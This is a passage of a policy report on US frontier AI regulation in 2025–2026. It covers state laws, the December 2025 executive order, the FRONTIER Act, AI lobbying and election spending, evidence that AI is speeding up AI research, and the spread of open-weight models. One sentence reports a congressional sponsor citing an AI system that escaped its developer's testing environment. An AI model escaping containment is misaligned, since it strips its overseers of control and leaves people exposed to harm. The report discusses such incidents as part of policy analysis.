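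None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026) describes a wider retreat from broad laws after governors objected to them. State legislators have since turned to narrower subjects, such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI.

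### The executive order against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with listed laws would lose some of their money from a $42 billion broadband programme. He also told officials to recommend that Congress pass a law overriding conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

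The order binds federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Commerce would have to refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a judge would have to block it. The Commerce list was due on 11 March 2026. It had still not appeared when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

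Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the only state law the order named was Colorado's, on discrimination by AI systems. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the law, although Colorado had repealed it by then. The lawsuit was probably only one reason for the repeal, since Colorado had already postponed the law and its governor had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024.

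In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The threat of litigation may discourage a small state even if the federal government would lose in court. But it has not stopped states in general. Illinois, for example, passed its frontier law five months after the order.

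### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) notes that the draft defined development broadly.

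Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the ban would have covered a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws, but Trahan's office is the better source on what the sponsors intended.

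Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage, while a ceiling stops them from requiring more.

The sponsors narrowed the proposal and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as companies get larger, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

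| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer that trains a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| More than $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly audit |
| More than $5 billion in revenue, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess how well it controls its risks |

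The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require the secretary to find again that the model posed such a risk. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, which is about 7 per cent of daily revenue for a company that makes $5 billion a year.

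Under the new bill, states could not impose new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It mentions no end date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have lapsed after three years. The new bill would therefore override fewer state laws than the June draft, but possibly for longer.

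Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but objected to its remaining preemption of state law and to the removal of the draft's whistleblower protection. California's own protection for employees might survive, since it isn't among the subjects the bill bars states from regulating.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
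| SB 53, California | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal agencies | In force | Yes, but they risk lawsuits and lost grants |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Discussion draft only | Not on development, for three years |
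| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Not enacted | Not on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |

Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Gladstone had told Parliament much the same about railways in 1844. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The sponsors had a finished draft and a frightening incident, but the bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

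That would close one policy window, but another may open immediately. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue after the Democrats' victory in November, but says a national standard and tougher oversight are possible.

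### Whether a national law would close the window

Carson argues that a weak national law could close the governance window by stopping states from passing stronger ones. The best historical example is Section 230, which overrode conflicting state laws and created no agency that might have noticed problems and asked Congress for more power.

The counterargument is that even a weak law builds the institutions that later rules depend on. The weak Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the commission that later drafted the much stronger bill of 1906. The FRONTIER Act would similarly create a regulator, a register of developers and a steady supply of audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

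The FRONTIER Act is also stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or give anyone the power to suspend a model. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, but several of those quoted also list faults. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This matters for the governance window because the new regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

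*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, warns that the bill could displace state laws and then fail in court itself. Americans would then have neither set of rules, as happened briefly with interstate railroad rates after the *Wabash* decision.

Some limits in the bill would be hard to notice at first, like the omissions that crippled the 1887 Act. The regulator could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it, and the states could not fill the gap with disclosure or audit rules. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power.

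An expiry date on preemption would reduce the danger. If Congress did nothing for three years, states could act again, so companies that wanted a single national rule would have a reason to support its renewal and accept improvements to it. Without one, companies that like the existing rule gain from every year Congress fails to act. States could also stand aside voluntarily. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

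The case for preemption is also serious. If fifty states wrote different audit rules, developers would spend money on paperwork that didn't improve safety, and small companies would have the most trouble complying. So far, however, the three frontier laws are similar and exempt small companies from most requirements, so this argument is stronger against some future set of state laws than against the existing ones.

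### What governments have not settled internationally

Countries have agreed on even less than the American states have. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies and exempts national security. The EU and the American states also set different thresholds and deadlines. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models.

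In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so two companies could both honour it while accepting very different levels of risk. It might still supply the wording for later laws, as the Seoul promises did in California. It could also make binding rules seem less urgent, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did.

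## Frontier AI: lobbying, election money and what companies ask for

AI companies and their owners now fund both sides of the American debate over regulation. In the 2026 elections, the president of OpenAI and two prominent investors financed a network that supports light rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that favors stricter ones. In the historical cases, lobbying came before both successes and failures, so what companies ask for is more informative than how much they spend.

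### What the lobbying figures count

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies report their costs every quarter, and the outside firms they hire report what each client paid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds up the outside firms' reports. The firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier.

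That total is too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. It covers any report that mentions one of a long list of keywords, including "robotics" and "self-driving". Firms don't have to divide a client's fees by subject, so if a hospital company paid $100,000 for lobbying on Medicare, drug prices and AI, the whole $100,000 would count. The total also includes spending by groups that want stricter rules. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbies for copyright protection, paid outside firms more than $1 million, an amount comparable to Nvidia's. But the total leaves out lobbying by companies' own staff.

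Companies' own reports are better for comparing one with another. These are the figures for early 2026 from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026):

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
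| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent only $360,000 on lobbying and OpenAI $560,000. Meta spends much more, but its spending barely grew between the third quarter of 2025, when it was $5.8 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), and the third quarter of 2026, when it was $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

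OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to only $4.4 million, including $1.25 million for Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). POGO may also have counted fees that outside firms reported, so its growth rates are more useful than its total.

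AI developers spend roughly as much on federal lobbying as Facebook did in the early 2010s, according to the companies' own federal reports, the same measure used earlier for Facebook. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, compared with Facebook's $3.9 million in 2012. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million. At that rate it would spend about $7 million in the year, compared with Facebook's $9.3 million in 2014. Adjusting for inflation would make the recent sums slightly smaller relative to Facebook's.

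Some of Anthropic's increase had little to do with safety laws. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline. Its lobbying reports list both defence procurement and export controls. Much of the spending may have been a response to what the government had already done to the company, so the totals alone don't show that Anthropic was fighting regulation.

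### What the disclosures leave out

A company can pay for strategy, advertising or public relations without reporting it as lobbying. The Washington firm Forbes Tate advises the AI defence company TurbineOne on its message but isn't registered to lobby for it, so the firm's fees don't appear in federal lobbying reports. Those reports also omit the lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most American AI laws, and companies don't have to disclose in them whether they supported or opposed a bill.

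Gifts to politicians' projects are another separate category. Technology executives have helped pay for President Trump's reconstruction of the East Wing, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that such gifts may achieve more than conventional lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated federal AI policy. This claim is plausible but very hard to test, because the administration favoured rapid AI development anyway.

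### Two political networks

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that the Brockmans jointly gave another $25 million.

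The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. One of its leaders, Brad Carson, criticised the June draft of the federal AI bill for overriding state laws. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made two gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

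The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for a group's staff and policy advertising, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much of the network's election money came from people connected with Anthropic.

In 2025, Meta set up its own committees to support candidates for state office, first in California and then in other states, and promised the committees tens of millions of dollars. Totals for congressional races don't include that money.

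Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. Sataua's figure is lower, at $79 million, because it covers only what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. The remaining money from the larger total presumably went to other activities or was not spent. The $79 million is about 2 per cent of the $4 billion that all outside groups spent on congressional races, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026).

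### The Bores primary and the November races

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in New York City. Sataua puts the spending on Bores slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

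Bores lost in June. Leading the Future had kept a well-known author of AI regulation out of Congress, which may have worried other legislators. But its opponents had spent nearly twice as much on the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation.

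The networks were much less active in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributed this to fear of a public backlash. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Its caution may also have been a cheap way to gain allies, because a donor can earn the gratitude of a candidate who is going to win anyway.

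| Race in November | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's Republican committee and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, from Leading the Future; $860,000 for Scott Singer, from Public First | Moskowitz won |
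| Nebraska, Senate | $270,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Ricketts won |

In Florida, as in New York, the network that spent less was on the winning side. Some of Leading the Future's early victories did not last. It spent $500,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She won the primary but lost in November.

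The success rates that committees often advertise can be misleading. After the New York primary, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent for the whole election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates Fairshake's races by how close they were. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

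### Comparison with the crypto industry

AI super PACs partly copied Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that built up a large fund to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation and reward those who didn't. According to White's tracker, which covers both industries, crypto committees spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, more than twice the AI committees' $79 million. The AI money was also split between two opposing sides, whereas the crypto money was mostly on one side.

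The crypto industry's experience with Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, shows why such spending shouldn't be judged from one election. Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent heavily against him, and Fairshake took the credit. The industry spent $64 million to stop him returning in 2026, but he won. Republicans did well nationally in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026, which may explain both results better than the money does. Even so, a legislator who believed in 2024 that Fairshake could end a career might have voted differently. White argues that Fairshake's influence depends largely on such fear and that the 2026 defeats have weakened it.

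### What the Democratic victory does and does not show

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped them. This is plausible, since Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and local voters supported almost every measure to restrict data centres. But a voter can oppose a data centre and still choose a candidate because of prices or the president, so these facts don't show how many votes AI changed.

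The defeats of AI-funded Republicans may have had little to do with AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and other rich donors also did badly that night. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, lists two billionaires who lost their own races and a Texas candidate backed by Elon Musk. The Democratic victory was not a success for Public First either, since it had also supported Republicans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

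### Companies and employees who ask for rules

By late June, groups favouring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to a count by the publication Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is wrong for elections.

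On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request was more limited than a call for an immediate halt, because governments would first need a way to check that companies in other countries were slowing down too.

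Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. These steps were voluntary, and a company can reverse them when a competitor gets ahead. In the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Blocking a fast-track attempt is easy, so this was weaker evidence of opposition than a defeat in an ordinary vote would have been.

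In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed binding rules for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government would be able to block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

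OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Altman went to Washington to support broad regulation in the years after ChatGPT's release, and he backed the slowdown in 2026. But the company's president was one of the largest donors to a network that wants light rules. A company's public statements, its lobbying and its executives' personal donations may all support different policies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

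David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of the same thing. James Lewis, a former diplomat, explained the suspicion to Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

George Stigler's theory of regulation lends some support to the charge. If testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. A company that already tests its models would also have less to change than a rival that doesn't. Some rules would suit companies that keep their models on their own servers, as Anthropic does. For example, if a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that had let the public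 download its model could not comply.

The waiting period is harder to explain as a way of protecting the leaders. The company with the strongest model would have to stop first, and its competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. The leading company would also keep paying for computing power while it waited. Small companies could be exempt, as they are from most duties in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's list also does not include the kind of protection that American railroads wanted when they asked Congress to legalise their pools.

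The employees' letter is some evidence that concern about safety is genuine, because a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. It is not proof, because employees of a leading company could also gain if slower progress preserved its lead. Leading the Future's donors have a financial interest in a national law that would free AI companies from stricter state rules. A company could therefore profit from the policies that either network supports.

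A rule can be good even if companies support it out of self-interest. Many railroads welcomed the 1903 ban on secret rebates, which also helped shippers who had not received them. The charge of capture would be much stronger if Anthropic tried to write a law that exempted its own practices or raised costs mainly for smaller rivals. For now, the charge justifies reading a bill's thresholds and exemptions carefully, but it is a weak reason to reject outside testing.

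### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. In Pew surveys published that year, 58 per cent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far.

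Such answers are easy to give, and they don't show whether anyone would change their vote over a bill on audits or incident reports. They also predate the events of 2026. More recently, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cited a CNN poll from September in which more than 75 per cent of people expressed fears about the growth of AI. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their own area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life.

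If Pepper Culpepper is right that business loses much of its influence when voters pay attention, these attitudes should make lobbying against AI rules less effective. But people can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bills, whereas few will ever read a developer's safety framework. Lobbyists may therefore struggle to defend data centres in public but still shape the technical details of laws on models.

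Limits on data centre construction are popular, but companies are likely to be more united against them than against testing rules. Although Anthropic and OpenAI's president have paid for opposing campaigns on AI rules, both companies need far more computing power, and construction limits would leave equipment unused. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, spent $420,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

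## Frontier AI: whether the technology could outrun lawmaking

Concentration, lock-in, standards and lobbying all affect how strongly people will resist a rule. A legislature that meets little resistance can still act too late if the technology changes before the rule takes effect, or if copies of it have spread too widely to be recalled. Television came closest to this among the historical cases, when the number of sets grew tenfold in the two years around the FCC's colour decision. AI developers now use AI to do their research, which could leave lawmakers much less time.

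### Evidence that research is speeding up

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The index METR used, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

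The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

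Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than double if it has doubled the pace of progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose progress used to be 100 units a year, 40 from computing power and 60 from methods. Doubling the total without extra growth in computing power requires 160 units from methods, about 2.7 times as many as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. After allowing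 for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close. But people are bad at judging such gains. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for relying on a small staff survey.

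OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A person still has to do any essential step that an agent fails at, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the highest success rates suggest.

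### How far the forecasts disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply revised its forecasts after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

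These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. At that point, the three researchers' most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later, and they now suspect that their model was wrong. METR's report was also the biggest single reason for their new dates, so those dates add little independent support to the report.

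Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion in AI capability before 2029 that produces systems better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both still thought that governments needed a serious plan. That is reasonable, because a one in five chance within about two years is high for something that might be impossible to undo.

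In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes society. Even if a model proposed a new drug in an afternoon, for example, the clinical trial would still take years. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced.

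If they are right, legislators have more time than the benchmark scores suggest to regulate AI in hiring, medicine or schools, because employers, hospitals and schools must first adopt it. That reasoning applies less to harms that don't depend on adoption, since an AI agent can break into a company's computers even if the company hasn't adopted AI itself.

### From a bill to enforceable duties

The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that AI models could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The estimate was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling about every five months. The intervals between these models also shrank, from 21 months to eight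 and then six.

The table compares that rate with the time five laws took from introduction to their first enforceable duties.

| Law | Introduced | Duties began | Months | Growth in task length at one doubling every five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law | March 2024 | January 2025 | 10 | 4 times |
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 5 times |
| Australian minimum age | November 2024 | December 2025 | 13 | 6 times |
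| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 21 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | Over 1,000 times |

Even the fastest of these laws took long enough for two doublings. The EU's rules for hiring software will have taken 79 months if they start in December 2027 as planned.

Some rules, however, still work as models improve. A duty to report accidents applies to a model that can work for 12 hours just as it did to one that could work for four minutes. Rules that contain a number or a test become outdated more easily. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites an Epoch AI estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and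 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The two-year figure is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. The leading developers would probably still exceed both thresholds because they also keep increasing their computing power. But companies two years behind them could match the 2026 model without being subject to California's duties and, a few months later, to the EU's strictest ones.

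The timing is also tight for the FRONTIER Act. If its sponsors reintroduce it in January 2027 and Congress passes it in six months, the new regulator's main rules would be due 180 days later, around January 2028. That is after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. If Erdil's median date is right, Congress could fail to pass the bill several times and still have a decade left.

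Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power to do so. The export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline in June 2026 required no new statute. Similarly, once a law lets an official suspend dangerous models, the official could respond to each new model in days. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also give governments more time by lengthening the interval between models.

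### Published models cannot be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. When a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a regulator can order the developer to change the model or switch it off. Once the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page but can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

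A rule on release must therefore come before a model's weights are published. The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines took the same approach when they banned outdoor releases. Rules made after publication can still bind cloud companies that host the model, firms that build it into products, and developers planning to publish the next one. Because the largest models need expensive chips, these rules would stop many users, but not a government or criminal group with its own computers.

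How early lawmakers must act depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 they are still only months behind. If the lag is six months and a law takes 12, legislators would need to introduce the bill six months before the dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. They would have to act on a forecast, which Collingridge thought they could not rely on.

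A lag measured in months can also be misleading. If progress has doubled in speed, a model six months behind is missing what used to be a year's worth of improvement. The lag is longer still when measured against developers' unreleased models, which are ahead of the ones they sell. The delay before release gives legislators some warning, but only if somebody tells them what the unreleased models can do.

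Stealing a model's weights could have much the same effect as publishing them. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, argues that companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a highly capable system and American companies would no longer be able to slow down safely. A thief would probably not share the weights, so the model would spread less widely than if it were published, but no American law could bring it back.

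American law alone cannot control the publication of AI models, because a rule in California or Washington would not stop a Chinese company from publishing one for the whole world to download. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and would put much more effort into resilience, which means preparing hospitals, banks and other institutions to withstand misuse. Those preparations remain useful after a model is released, though they cannot reverse the release.

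### When early action helps and when it misfires

Collingridge assumed that control gets harder as knowledge improves. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) add, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, that control may also stop working. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Suppose a health department can trace 1,000 cases at once and an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every week. The department can still contain the outbreak after three weeks, when there are 800 cases. After four weeks there are 1,600, and the same staff cannot catch up even with better information about the disease.

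Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can therefore decline as the evidence improves. They are describing AI systems connected to financial markets, water supplies and other networks, where one failure can cause others. The analogy fits published weights well, but it fits a model on a company's own servers less well because the company can switch the model off, at least until too many other services depend on it.

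Lawmakers can also make the opposite mistake of writing a rule early and aiming it at the wrong thing. CFG warns that the window for AI governance is narrowing, but also says that the EU's AI Act may be premature and may lock institutions into an approach that doesn't suit the technology. The Act took more than three years to pass and left out military uses and most effects on jobs. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives an older American example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Taken literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison.

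CFG also expected the AI Act to be hard to amend, yet the EU amended it within about eight months of the Commission proposing changes in November 2025. The amendment mostly postponed duties, which companies welcomed, so it does not show that adding duties would be as easy. Kolt and colleagues prefer rules with a built-in way to change them, such as the AI Act's provisions for updating certain parts without a new law. But flexible rules can also be easier to undo. Kolt and colleagues note that a president can quickly cancel a predecessor's executive order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order on AI.

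### The break-in at Hugging Face

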